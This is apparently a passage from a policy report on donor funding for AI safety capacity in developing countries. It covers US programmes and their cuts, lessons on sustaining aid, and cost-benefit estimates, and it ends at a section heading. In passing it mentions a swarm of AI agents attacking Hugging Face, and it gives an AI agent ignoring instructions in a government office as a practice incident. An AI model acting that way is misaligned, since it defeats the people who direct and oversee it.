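Foreign charities, public bodies and international organisations could apply to the 2024 rights programme. Only organisations based in the United States could apply for the 2026 adoption programme and the Pax Silica project. An earlier competition on AI and dangerous molecules had also excluded foreign non-profits. Under the 2026 programme's rules, a local university could take part only as a partner of a US organisation, even if its staff knew the ministry and spoke the language.

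The adoption programme creates a more serious problem, because a company could advise a country on how to regulate the products it hopes to sell there. The department strongly encourages applicants to form groups that include AI technology providers, and the winners may help partner governments write rules for AI. Companies know things that regulators need to know, so excluding them completely would be a mistake. They could give evidence in public, and someone without a product to sell could draft the rules.

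The Pax Silica competition gave organisations about a week to design an international customs system that might cost $50 million. The U.S. State Department announced the competition on 12 August, and its listing for the *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) gives 14 August as the posting date and 20 August as the deadline. Any organisation that submitted a good proposal on time had probably started work well before the announcement.

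### What happened to the American programmes

The first AI Connect was a $1.3 million agreement, according to the Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Center*. It finished after 16 webinars and workshops in New Delhi, São Paulo, Prague and Nairobi. The State Department then gave the Atlantic Council a second agreement, titled "Promoting American Leadership, Democratic Values, and Economic Prosperity in Artificial Intelligence", according to Potomac Officers Club's *Atlantic Council to Continue Work Under State Department's AI Connect II*.

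The Atlantic Council announced that AI Connect II, which began on 27 March 2024, would last a year and include thirteen webinars. The programme's page lists only eight, the last on 6 November 2024, and one regional workshop, in Ho Chi Minh City. There may have been others that the page doesn't list. If the programme did stop in November, the freeze on foreign aid that Donald Trump ordered on 20 January 2025 came too late to explain the missing December session.

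Meridian International Center won the $3 million rights programme. Its *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI* promised workshops, exchanges and attendance at UN events over 36 months, with the Atlantic Council as a partner. If the work had started on the department's timetable, it would run until August 2027. The chapters on leadership and technology in Meridian's report for 2025 don't mention the programme, though they describe an event on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and another on helping small businesses adopt AI.

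That omission is weak evidence of a cut, because annual reports leave things out and Meridian had more than 300 events and exchanges to choose from. But the programme would have been an obvious target. Devex's *Scoop* reported that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had ended hundreds of awards before the official review of its aid began. The official in charge said some of them conflicted with Trump's order against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Meridian's programme had "inclusive" in its title and promised to align with human rights and equity.

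The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI had even worse timing. The department planned to add $10 million of its own, according to a 17 January announcement by YÖK (2025), Türkiye's higher education council. Interested organisations had until 31 January to respond, but by then Trump had been president for eleven days and had frozen most new aid. Granted AI's *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI* indicates that the department's page on the partnership has since moved to its archive for 2021 to 2025. The companies could have continued without the government, and some run similar schemes of their own, but there is no public account of how much of the $100 million they delivered under this one.

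The State Department ran these programmes, so the closure of USAID affected them less directly. USAID stopped running foreign assistance on 1 July 2025. HigherGov's *List of Terminated USAID Contracts and Grants* showed about 5,600 cancelled contracts, without separating those that involved AI. One known loss is USAID's support for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern AI. The State Department had wanted its rights programme to build on that support and USAID's other AI work.

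The larger loss was probably USAID's staff. They worked in more than 60 missions abroad and knew which official could get a decision made and which ministry had left its last donated computers unused. The State Department has embassies nearly everywhere, but far fewer of their staff manage aid projects. A programme designed in Washington in 2026 therefore has less local knowledge to draw on, even when its budget is larger.

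One safety project did return under the new administration. In July 2026, the U.S. State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* offered $4 million to develop safeguards against the misuse of AI models that design or predict molecules. These models can help chemists find drugs or poisons. The department had run a competition with the same title and budget in November 2024. The repeat could mean that officials of both parties think the problem is important, or that nobody received the money the first time.

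### Other donors

Britain and Canada have focused more on research. In November 2023 they joined the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners in announcing an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. Britain promised £38 million of this. The programme's aims included at least eight AI research laboratories at African universities, better AI for speakers of 46 African languages, and help for at least ten countries to write regulations. Canada's International Development Research Centre has managed much of the work.

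One weakness that Adan and colleagues found in African evaluation projects was that outsiders often controlled the computers. University laboratories could fix this, but only if they owned their equipment or had a long contract for it. The programme's later years may be at risk because Britain decided in 2025 to cut its total aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027.

Japan promised in August 2025 to train 30,000 people in Africa in AI and data science over three years, six times the 5,000 places Xi Jinping offered over five years. China had already promised ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. Both governments mainly offered general skills rather than training for testers or response teams. Neither government has a commercial measure as simple as the American count of deals, although Japanese and Chinese companies could benefit from a workforce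 trained on their products.

The UN's much larger plans include the proposed fund, with a target of about $3 billion, and a network of 27 centres for building AI capacity. If the $3 billion were divided equally among the 118 countries that the UN found to be outside all seven major governance initiatives, each would get about $25 million, roughly what the minimal American testing centre would cost for one year. In practice, much of the money would go on computing, data and general skills, which most governments want more urgently than testers.

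### How much of the money is for safety

The table lists what donors announced or offered, which may be more than they spent.

| Programme | Amount | Main purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Connect (US) | $1.3 million | Training in responsible AI policy | Finished |
| AI Connect II (US) | No figure announced | Training in responsible AI policy | Awarded; last listed event November 2024 |
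| Rights-respecting AI (US) | Up to $3 million | AI policy and human rights | Awarded to Meridian; may have been cut |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (US and companies) | Over $100 million from the partners; $10 million planned by the State Department | Access to computing, training and data | Page archived; no confirmed grants |
| Security of AI developers (US) | $2 million | Preventing theft of AI systems | Closed to applicants in May 2024; no confirmed award |
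| Protecting critical technologies (US) | Up to $30 million | Preventing theft of many technologies | Closed in January 2025; no confirmed awards |
| Molecular models (US) | $4 million, offered twice | Safeguards against weapons misuse | Second competition closed in July 2026; no confirmed awards |
| Edge AI Package (US) | Up to $200 million | Smartphones with trusted software | Opened in February 2026; no confirmed awards |
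| AI Innovation and Adoption (US) | $4 million | Adoption of American AI | Closed in May 2026; no confirmed award |
| Pax Silica AI project (US) | About $50 million | Tracking AI supply chains | Closed in August 2026; no confirmed awards |
| AI for Development (UK, Canada and others) | £80 million, about $100 million | African research, languages and regulation | Under way; British aid is shrinking |
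| Training in Africa (Japan) | 30,000 people | AI and data skills | Promised for 2025–2028 |
| Training places (China) | 5,000 people | General AI training | Promised over five years |
| Capacity fund (UN) | Target of about $3 billion | Computing, data and skills | No firm donors |

The American public funding with a known amount totals about $304 million, counting the repeated competition on molecular models once and excluding the companies' $100 million. Under a strict definition, about $9 million of this, or 3 per cent, counts as safety funding. That includes the molecular models, the security of AI developers and a share of the $30 million competition. AI safety and security was the last of that competition's nine objectives, so a fair guess for its share is a ninth of the money, or $3.3 million.

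A generous definition would include the whole $30 million and the training in responsible AI policy, which together come to about $40 million, or 13 per cent. Adding the Pax Silica project would raise the share to 30 per cent, but that would count customs clearance as AI safety.

Under Biden, the department offered about $50 million on this list, of which between 19 and 80 per cent was for safety, depending mostly on how the $30 million competition is classified. The 2026 competitions offered $258 million, of which only the $4 million for molecular models, less than 2 per cent, was clearly for safety. The share fell this much between administrations mainly because the department added a very large smartphone programme.

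These estimates are rough and exclude the classified programmes of intelligence agencies and the armed forces. The office behind the $30 million competition sought proposals worth $105 million for all its work in 2026, according to HigherGov's *2026 CTR Non-Proliferation Programing* (2026). If a tenth of this were spent on securing AI, the share for 2026 would rise to about 5 per cent.

Aid that doesn't build AI safety capacity can still be useful. A country without reliable electricity or computers may get more from better access to them than from a testing unit. But a donor shouldn't report spending on smartphones, for example, as spending on AI safety.

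The British and Canadian programme does better on this measure, though it isn't mainly about safety either. If a fifth of its money went to helping countries regulate AI, that would be £16 million, or about $20 million. This is twice the strict American figure, although the programme is a third of the size of the American one.

### Whether a donor's own interest helps or harms

Critics of tied aid, which recipients have to spend on the donor's goods, say that it costs too much and puts the donor's needs first. Estimates usually find that tying raises the cost of the goods by 15 to 30 per cent. With AI, the larger danger is that tied aid weakens the recipient's judgement. Officials who have learned to use one company's tools, received its credits and written their rules with its advice will find it hard to notice the company's faults, or to act on the ones they do notice.

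Rivalry between donors also causes problems. In the adoption programme, the State Department wants to limit the influence of Chinese models and standards. Countries have good security reasons to keep a foreign government's technology out of sensitive networks. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a new testing unit that avoided them would lose some of the best models to practise on and could not advise local businesses that had already installed them.

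Defenders of donor interest can point out that the UN fund, which no donor controls and which favours no country's exports, has no firm funding, while the Edge AI Package, which openly favours particular phone software, has up to $200 million. Legislators have to explain foreign aid to voters who may prefer to spend the money at home, and "this will sell American products" is a simpler explanation than "this will help another country's officials ask better questions". PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* quotes the State Department making much the same case for the Pax Silica project, saying it showed that partnership was "backed by real investment".

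Aid that serves exports can also benefit the recipient country. The adoption programme is supposed to teach officials to set up and maintain AI systems with less help from consultants. Those skills would be useful in an emergency, regardless of who made the system. The leading American developers have also let outside institutes test their models, so a country that chose one of these models over an untested alternative might well be safer.

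Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates a donor's interest in preventing harm from its interest in making sales. A donor that wants fewer hijacked servers or stolen models benefits when the partner becomes more competent, even if the partner finds embarrassing faults, whereas a donor that wants to sell AI benefits from some kinds of competence and loses from others. If the donor would want the partner's testers to keep quiet about a serious flaw in its best-selling product, someone else should pay for the testing.

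Countries could accept money from self-interested donors for incident response, security and chip tracing, where the donor's interest mostly matches their own. They should try to fund testing and regulation themselves, or get the money from several donors, so that no single donor can stop the work by leaving. Very small states may not have that choice. For them, a tied programme with a published contract is probably better than none, provided they stay free to buy from other suppliers.

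### Another way to spend $3 million

The money for the rights programme could instead have gone to one country with a weak response team. At the costs assumed earlier, $1 million a year would pay for five local analysts ($500,000), one resident adviser paid at the American rate ($350,000), monitoring tools ($100,000) and regular drills run by a neighbouring country ($50,000). In return, the government would give the team authority to disconnect ministry websites and would warn the donor about attacks that could spread.

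This design would have the donor bet heavily on one government and give nothing to eleven or more others. It would also be a poor way to demonstrate leadership at the UN. But the donor would learn from the first year's drills how many of the 200 websites the team had missed.

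## Making assistance last after the funding ends

A good drill in the first year doesn't show that the five analysts will still have jobs after the donor's last payment. Most of the AI safety programmes in the last section began in 2024 or later, and several have no confirmed award, so nobody can yet study what remains five years after the money stops. Donors have spent much longer guarding nuclear material, training police to deal with cybercrime and preparing health ministries for epidemics.

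### What remained in Russia

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American officials feared that its nuclear weapons and material would fall into the wrong hands. Congress authorised money to help the successor states destroy or guard them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, followed this work for more than two decades.

By 2003 the United States had provided $6.4 billion, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The Defense Department had helped Russia destroy 463 nuclear submarines, long-range bombers and strategic missiles. The Energy Department had installed security systems that helped protect 32 per cent of Russia's weapons-usable nuclear material. The destruction was most certain to last, because a dismantled submarine needs no guards or spare parts. But treaties already required Russia to scrap many of these weapons,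 so the aid may mainly have speeded up the work.

Guarding the material had no such end point. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) reports that the Energy Department spent more than $1 billion over two decades on fences, cameras, container seals, databases and training at dozens of Russian sites. Progress was hard to measure from early on. In 2003 GAO blamed delays on Russia's refusal to let Americans into many sites. In 2007 it found that the department counted a building as "secured" after limited upgrades, even if it planned more.

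American law originally required Russia to take over all the upkeep by January 2013. GAO warned in December 2010 that this was unlikely, and Congress moved the deadline to January 2018. But Russia ended nearly all the cooperation in December 2014, in response to US sanctions over Ukraine. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of modern fencing, guard towers and sensors. At another, Russia pulled out before signing contracts totalling $1.3 million to move the guards closer and update the alarm software.

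The Americans had been preparing for a handover, though not such a sudden one. They rated 25 sites on seven things each needed to keep its systems working, such as trained staff, spare parts, a budget and regular tests. Between the ratings GAO reported in 2010 and the last round, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. The sites improved most at having an organisation with clear roles and plans. When the Americans left, testing whether the systems worked and finding the money to run them were still among the most common concerns.

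Accounts of what happened next are partly guesswork, because the Americans lost their access and Russia refused GAO's requests for interviews. Independent experts told GAO that the sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were probably not doing enough to stop thefts by their own staff. Russian managers had always worried more about outsiders, and their government did not require adequate protection against insiders. If the experts are right, the protections that lasted were the ones local managers already wanted.

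This suggests that most governments will keep paying for the parts of an AI programme that protect them against foreign hackers. They may be less willing to fund a unit that advises against buying a chatbot a minister has already announced, so a donor who wants that unit to last should get its powers written into law early.

### Laws came more easily than arrests

American departments also train police, prosecutors and judges abroad to deal with cybercrime. For GAO's *Global Cybercrime* (2023), auditors interviewed officials and seven experts from international organisations, and collected results from three departments. They found individual successes. In major terrorism investigations, for example, Indonesian police had used a cybercrime unit and laboratory that American officials helped them set up. But the State Department had never evaluated the effort as a whole. It planned to evaluate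 one training centre in Estonia, and officials thought that evaluation was enough to satisfy the department's rules.

After GAO recommended a broader evaluation, the department completed one in June 2025, according to GAO. It covered projects active in the 2019 to 2023 financial years. The evaluators found that the programme had made significant progress on three of its four goals, including getting partner countries to pass cybercrime laws and join treaties and information-sharing networks. On the fourth goal, enforcement, they documented more arrests, seizures, prosecutions and convictions, but only in selected priority countries.

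This is a respectable result, since prosecutors need a law to bring cases. But the department was evaluating its own programme, and arrests might also have risen because there was more cybercrime. The evaluation is better evidence that aid can help a country pass a law than that it can make the country enforce one.

GAO's interviews suggest why enforcement is harder. One expert had taught officers who had no computers, or no forensic laboratory with internet access. Some senior officials would not let their staff use what they had learned, so American trainers often had to start with the bosses. Some participants didn't work on cybercrime and got their places through political influence. A donor could prevent some of these problems cheaply by asking each participant's employer, before the course, what the participant will do differently afterwards and with what equipment.

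Posting specialists abroad for long periods may work better than running courses, though GAO did not compare the two directly. The FBI places cyber specialists in embassies to work with local investigators every day, and credits them with faster information sharing and joint operations. The reported results of a course in Kazakhstan were positive verbal feedback and a plan to take more courses. This comparison is unfair if the FBI mostly posts people to countries whose police are already good. A resident specialist may also end up doing the local team's work for them. A donor could test for this by sending the specialist on a month's leave in the second year and seeing whether the local team can handle a drill.

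Researchers can also compare countries' overall ratings. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at Oxford, for example, places countries on a five-stage scale from "start-up" to "dynamic". But wealth usually helps a country get both a better rating and better defences, so a link between the two wouldn't show that aid had worked.

### Health security scores and COVID-19

Health researchers' ratings have been tested much more harshly. In a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), national officials and outside experts score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The first versions had about 49 indicators, each scored from 1 to 5. Governments and donors in the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership begun in 2014, have used these scores to find gaps and track progress.

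Uganda's overall score rose from 50 per cent in 2017 to 60 per cent in 2021, according to *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan*. Seventeen indicators improved, 31 stayed the same and one got worse. The indicators measure very different things. Uganda got the top mark on one immunisation indicator because vaccines were available in every district. It got the bottom mark on one emergency preparedness indicator because the government had not finalised a draft plan, and finishing that plan would be enough to raise the mark.

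Part of Uganda's gain may also be due to its scoring itself in 2021, since governments tend to rate themselves generously. In *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, 127 governments gave their own disease surveillance an average of 88 out of 100 in 2016. In 74 countries that had a joint evaluation, the average was 3.3 out of 5, or 66 per cent. The two groups of countries were not identical, but the gap is large enough to make a ten-point rise in a self-assessment hard to interpret.

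Higher scores do seem to go with fewer deaths in ordinary years. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared 91 countries. They found that in 2019 each extra percentage point on the evaluation went with roughly 3 per cent fewer deaths from communicable diseases, after adjusting for age, wealth, access to health care and other differences.

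The pattern did not hold for COVID-19. Three months into the pandemic, countries with higher scores had recorded more deaths, and after six and twelve months there was no clear relationship. Countries with good laboratories may have counted deaths more completely, which would hide some of the benefit of being prepared. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also found that the scores were weak predictors of COVID-19 deaths in 96 countries. But its summary lists a maximum of more than three million deaths per million people, so some of its labels or units must be wrong.

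Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Evaluators mostly checked whether a country had policies, procedures and systems, and paid less attention to how good these were or whether the country could expand them quickly. By April 2020 the United States had done nearly four million tests and Nigeria nearly 7,000. Another reason they give is that political leaders, rather than public health agencies, made many of the important decisions.

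An AI response team could do well on paper and in routine drills and still be helpless against something like the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Routine competence is worth paying for because most attacks will be routine. But at least one drill a year should involve an attack the team has never seen, on a day when several other ministries also need help.

### How an institution can exist without working

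One explanation for these results is that governments and donors copy what a working institution looks like and never get it to work. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this "isomorphic mimicry", a term they adapted from sociologists who study organisations. It can happen without anyone intending to deceive:

1. A donor and a ministry agree to copy an institution that works in a richer country.
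2. They deliver the visible parts first, because a law, a building and an organisation chart are easier to finish than a change in how people work.
3. The donor counts these parts as progress and keeps paying. The institution has now won approval without doing its job.
4. Staff learn what earns approval. They follow procedures and write reports, and anyone who tries to solve an actual problem takes a risk for little reward.
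5. The new body then gets tasks far beyond its ability, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing". It fails, and people lose faith in the reform.

In the Solomon Islands, an international mission built a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse opened only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique got new budget laws and an advanced financial information system, and scored better on donors' criteria than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B for its rules but a C for carrying them out. Officials there said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

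The third example is rural India, where a survey in 1996 found that 48 per cent of teachers in several states were absent. The government then spent heavily on buildings, hiring and training. When the researchers returned in 2008, more children had enrolled and many schools looked better, but the preliminary figure for absent teachers was still 48 per cent.

Pritchett and colleagues chose cases they knew well, so the examples illustrate the theory but don't test it. Their most quoted numbers also depend heavily on the index used. They calculate that the 15 weakest states would take an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level of capability at their past rate of progress, but for Haiti, one index gives 583 years and another 4,080. These estimates show only that progress has been very slow.

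An AI safety institute could go the same way. A minister might open it in March, and by June it would have a logo, a website and a national strategy that a consultant adapted from a British one. By the end of the year its director would have spoken at four conferences. The donor would report having established an institute and trained 20 officials. But the institute would have no agreement with any AI company, its staff would never have tested a model, and no ministry would have to listen to them. If the health ministry then asked it to certify a diagnostic system within a month, the staff would have to either refuse and look useless or approve a system they had not tested.

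The staff could avoid that choice by starting with a small task. They could ask a chatbot 200 common medical questions in the national language, have two local doctors mark the answers, and send the ministry a list of the dangerous ones. They would need no special access to the model and could finish in a few weeks.

The theory can be applied too strictly, because every new institution looks like an empty shell at first. Even the British taskforce was little more than a name and a budget when Ian Hogarth arrived. A new institution should therefore be judged by whether it starts doing the work, and how soon.

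In *Building State Capability*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) advise reformers to start with a problem that local officials want to solve, try something small, and adjust it until it works. This is sensible for a ministry worried about its chatbot, but harder to apply to loss of control over AI, because officials can't use trial and error to prevent a disaster that must not happen even once. They can still practise on smaller incidents, such as an AI agent ignoring instructions in a government office.

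### Keeping trained people

An institute that does real work can lose that ability within a few years if its staff leave. American officials told GAO that people they had trained often moved to the private sector for better pay or positions. Experts on GAO's panel added that others were promoted or moved to a different part of the police without passing on what they knew to their replacements. Many had no career path that would have let them stay and use their skills.

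Losing trained staff will probably be a bigger problem in AI, because testers' skills are worth a lot to AI companies and testers can do much of the work from anywhere. If each of five analysts has a 30 per cent chance of leaving in any year, fewer than two of the original five will remain after three years, on average. With a 10 per cent chance, between three and four will remain. A donor that reports only the number of analysts trained would report five in both cases.

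Partner governments can at least make departures less damaging. Two people should be able to do each important task. Staff should write down how they ran a test, and train a colleague before they leave. The government could also require staff to stay for, say, two years after an expensive course abroad, though good candidates may not apply if that period is too long.

Staff who leave can still be useful to their country. An analyst who joins a local bank still protects local people, and could agree to help the government in an emergency. One who moves to an AI company abroad might at least take a former colleague's call about a serious flaw. The donor should therefore ask where people went as well as how many left.

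Donors can also pay people to stay, as the United States did in Russia, where it supplemented the incomes of thousands of weapons scientists. In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say this. Grant recipients may have differed from the others in other ways, but the money plausibly helped.

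The salary supplements in Russia were meant to keep people with dangerous skills from working for dangerous employers while the economy recovered. A response team isn't waiting for a recovery, so its supplements would have no natural end. Supplements can also draw the best people from other ministries, then leave them with a large pay cut when the programme ends.

### When the donor leaves

The American aid cuts of 2025 showed how fast a service can disappear when the donor runs it. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the United States had funded since the 1980s, went offline within days of the January freeze and came back only months later. Local institutions can try to replace some of the lost funding, as Nigeria's parliament did when it added about $200 million to the health budget, although approval does not guarantee that the money will be spent.

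Two cases can't show which skills or offices generally survive. Because the cuts were so sudden, researchers could learn a lot by comparing offices that lost their grants with similar offices that kept theirs. They should ask how many trained staff were still in the same job a year later, whether the equipment still worked, and who was paying. The comparison would need care because the administration deliberately ended some kinds of programme and spared others.

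Donors don't always plan for their own departure. The agency that ran the Russian programme now supports nuclear security in Ukraine and intends to hand some of the work to Ukrainian partners, but GAO's *Ukraine* found that the agency had no written plans for the handover. Officials said the war made planning difficult. GAO replied, reasonably, that the agency could write plans and change them later.

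For the $1 million-a-year response team in the last section, the handover could start immediately. The government might pay $100,000 of the $500,000 salary bill in the first year, $250,000 in the second and all of it in the third, by which time the analysts would be on the national payroll. When the resident adviser left, the government would have to find another $150,000 a year for tools and drills, instead of $650,000 all at once. The donor would save $850,000 over the three years and could set some of it aside to replace equipment later.

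Some governments can't afford even this, and a strict rule on sharing costs would exclude the countries with the weakest teams. There is also a case for funding a partner indefinitely instead of trying to make it self-sufficient. If a team in a poor country stops hijacked servers from attacking the donor's hospitals, the donor benefits every year and could pay every year, as it does for its own police. That would be more honest than giving a three-year grant and claiming in the final report that the work will continue without it. But the partner would then depend on the donor's politics, so it should ask for at least a year's notice before the money stops.

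### Warning signs in the first three years

The seven ratings from Russia are a useful model because the Americans assessed the sites while they could still fix problems. This shorter list applies the same idea to an AI safety institute or response team. The timing is a matter of judgement, since nobody has tested such a list on AI programmes.

| Year | Worrying signs | More reassuring signs |
|---|---|---|
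| First | There is a strategy and a website, but staff have tested nothing. The donor pays every salary. Equipment has arrived without a maintenance budget. | Staff have finished one small test or drill for a ministry that asked for it. The national budget includes some of the posts. |
| Second | The foreign adviser still runs every exercise. Nobody can name a decision that the team's work changed. When an analyst leaves, the work stops. | The team copes while the adviser is away. A ministry has repaired a system or delayed a purchase because of a finding. Staff train their own replacements. |
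| Third | The government asks for the same course again. The next national budget has no money for salaries or new equipment. The team publishes only good news. | The government pays the salaries. The team has handled an unfamiliar drill and published something that embarrassed a ministry or a supplier. |

One worrying sign in the first year is only a reason to ask questions, because laws and hiring take time. If staff have tested nothing after 18 months, the donor should stop buying equipment and find out why. The cause may be simple, such as a missing signature on a supplier agreement, but if the minister doesn't want the tests done, more training won't help.

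By the third year, while it still has staff in the country, the donor has to choose whether to commit to several more years, help the government shrink the team to a size it can afford, or move some of the work to a regional service. If the government can pay for only two analysts, they should probably keep the list of public systems up to date, retain the power to disconnect those systems, and leave model testing to neighbouring countries.

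## Judging whether the effort was worth it

A donor deciding in the third year whether to renew a programme needs to know what it has achieved so far. A foreign ministry that has briefed a president or sent a delegation to a summit also needs to know what that achieved. Both can judge any of the three measures by how much more harm governments prevent because of it, relative to the money and senior officials' attention it takes.

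### Baselines, counterfactuals and attribution

A baseline is the situation before a measure starts. The counterfactual is the situation that would have existed without it, and attribution means crediting a change to a particular measure. OECD and IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines all three in much the same way. (IsDB is the Islamic Development Bank.)

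In an earlier example, a response team could find a given piece of software on 40 of 200 ministry websites before its programme and on 130 afterwards, a gain of 90. Suppose the team in a similar country without aid went from 40 to 70 over the same period, a gain of 30, because the PHP attacks had frightened every government into listing its software. The programme would then deserve credit for about 60 websites. But one comparison country is weak evidence, and 60 would be too low if its team had picked up ideas from the aided team.

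The programme can be one of several causes of a change. OECD and IsDB also count a result as additional if it is larger, better or sooner than it would otherwise have been. That is probably the fairest way to credit the Nuclear Security Summits.

Because a single president has no comparison group, an evaluator can use contribution analysis, which means checking each step by which the measure was supposed to work. After a briefing, the evaluator would look for the government's earlier plans, the instruction that followed the meeting, and the official who drafted it. If a draft of the instruction was already circulating a month before the briefing, the briefing deserves little credit.

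Donors mostly report how many people they trained, workshops they held or governments they signed up. These counts are easy to attribute to a programme, because nobody could have attended its workshops if it hadn't held them. ECG's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, guidance for evaluators at development banks, explains that the counterfactual is harder to establish for higher-level results, where more outside factors intervene. The results that are easiest to credit to a programme are therefore usually the least important.

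ITU reports that technical help from the African Union had enabled 22 member states, 40 per cent of the union's members, to begin drafting national AI strategies by April 2025. That is a respectable output, but some of these states would probably have written a strategy anyway, and the count doesn't show whether any strategy led a ministry to hire someone to test AI systems.

Counts of trained officials also go out of date. One expert told GAO that people need continual updates to keep up with the technology criminals use, but a donor can keep counting an official as trained long after the course has become useless.

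### A few indicators

A donor could track outputs, outcomes and impact with a short list like this one:

| Level | Indicator | Visible within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Leaders briefed, with a record of what each government already planned | Yes |
| Output | Commitments in a forum's text that name an act, an owner and a date | Yes |
| Output | Analysts hired and still in post | Yes |
| Outcome | Officials who received new powers or money after a briefing or pledge | Sometimes |
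| Outcome | Share of vulnerable websites that the team finds in an unannounced drill | Yes |
| Outcome | Purchases that ministries changed because of a test | Usually in the second year |
| Impact | Time that attackers spend inside government systems, compared with similar countries | Rarely |
| Impact | Serious faults that developers fixed after a partner country reported them | Occasionally |

The list leaves out the number of reported attacks because that number may rise when the programme is working, since a better team will find attacks that were previously missed. Governments also define cybercrime differently, and officials told GAO that this makes its true cost hard to measure. The donor and the partner should agree on definitions before the first payment.

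Even good indicators are approximate. A team that expects every drill to involve PHP will get very good at finding PHP.

### What $3 million might buy

The calculation below is only an illustration. It multiplies the chance that a three-year, $3 million programme leaves behind a working unit by the chance that the unit then makes a difference in an incident or negotiation, and by the loss avoided if it does.

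GAO's *Counterterrorism* (2018) provides a rough starting point for the first number. The US Defense Department trained and equipped foreign units to fight terrorism, and reported that their overall capabilities had increased after 8 of 21 projects, or 38 per cent. Some of those units would have improved anyway. Others may have slipped back later, because fewer than three-quarters of the project proposals GAO examined had complete plans for sustaining the results. So 25 per cent seems a reasonable guess for a unit that exists only because of the programme and outlasts it. Better evidence is scarce even for large programmes. GAO's *Building Partner Capacity* (2023) still recommended that the department improve its evaluations of a later programme with $5.6 billion for at least 90 countries.

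The second number is an assumed 50 per cent chance that the unit makes a difference in the five years after the programme ends. The third is an avoided loss of $10 million. According to GAO, the FBI received more than 840,000 cybercrime complaints in 2021, with potential losses above $6.9 billion, or about $8,200 per complaint. A $10 million loss is roughly 1,200 times that average, so it represents a serious attack on a government system.

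With these middle values, the expected benefit is $1.25 million, or 42 cents for each dollar spent. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Expected benefit, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving a working unit | 10% | 25% | 40% | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| Chance that the unit matters | 20% | 50% | 80% | $0.5 million to $2 million |
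| Loss avoided | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $0.125 million to $12.5 million |

The size of the loss affects the result most, mainly because it is the hardest number to estimate. With both probabilities at their middle values, the programme breaks even if the unit avoids a loss of $24 million. The benefit is $20,000 if all three numbers are low and $32 million if all are high.

These figures exclude the partner's later costs. A unit that survives would need about $650,000 a year, and including that would raise the break-even loss to about $30 million. The figures also exclude any attacks the team stops while the donor is still paying, which would lower the break-even loss if counted.

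Before choosing a country, a donor can narrow its estimate of the potential loss by asking which systems the unit would protect and how much harm a week without them would do. A unit that protects the only national payment system could prevent much larger losses than one that protects ministry websites. But measuring losses in dollars favours rich countries, where the same attack does more financial damage, so the donor should also count the people who would miss a pension payment or an operation.

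The unit might find a fault that helps a ministry negotiate better terms with a supplier. That saving would probably be smaller but easier to check, because it would appear in the contract.

Some advocates would also count the chance of preventing a global catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the programme pays for itself if it reduces the probability by one in 333,000. Nobody can tell whether a response team reduces it by that much or by a thousand times less, and the same argument would justify almost any programme. An evaluator should accept the argument only from someone who can describe, step by step, how this particular team would help, and should then allow the same argument for competing uses of the money.

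### Briefings and forums on the same scale

Suppose an embassy spends $20,000 on staff time and travel to ask a leader to let an existing official disconnect ministry systems in an emergency. The briefing raises the chance that the leader agrees by 5 percentage points, half the effect on the Brazilian mayors. Suppose also that the new authority, if granted, has a 20 per cent chance of preventing the same $10 million loss within five years. The expected benefit is then $100,000, five times the cost.

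| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Expected benefit, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the briefing, in percentage points | 1 | 5 | 10 | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Chance that the authority matters | 5% | 20% | 50% | $25,000 to $250,000 |
| Loss avoided | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $10,000 to $1 million |

These figures overstate the net benefit of the briefing because they leave out the value of senior attention. If the ambassador gets two hours a year with the president, a half-hour on AI uses a quarter of that time, which could have gone to a detained citizen or a vaccination campaign. On the middle assumptions, the AI briefing is the better choice only if the subject it displaces would have brought a net benefit of less than $80,000. Embassies have to rank such conversations even though they don't assign them dollar values. A briefing takes the least time from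 other subjects just after an incident, when the leader has asked for one.

Whether a briefing was worth the effort also depends on what the leader was asked to do. If a new $3 million unit returns 42 cents on the dollar, persuading a leader to pay for one makes the country worse off.

Suppose 20 governments each spend $100,000 on a forum's summit and make one pledge. If they keep 80 per cent of the pledges but would have taken half of those actions anyway, the summit produces eight new actions at $250,000 each. The briefings cost $400,000 for each additional leader who acts, because 19 out of 20 change nothing. These figures are close enough that slightly different assumptions would make the briefings cheaper.

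### Nine doublings in three years

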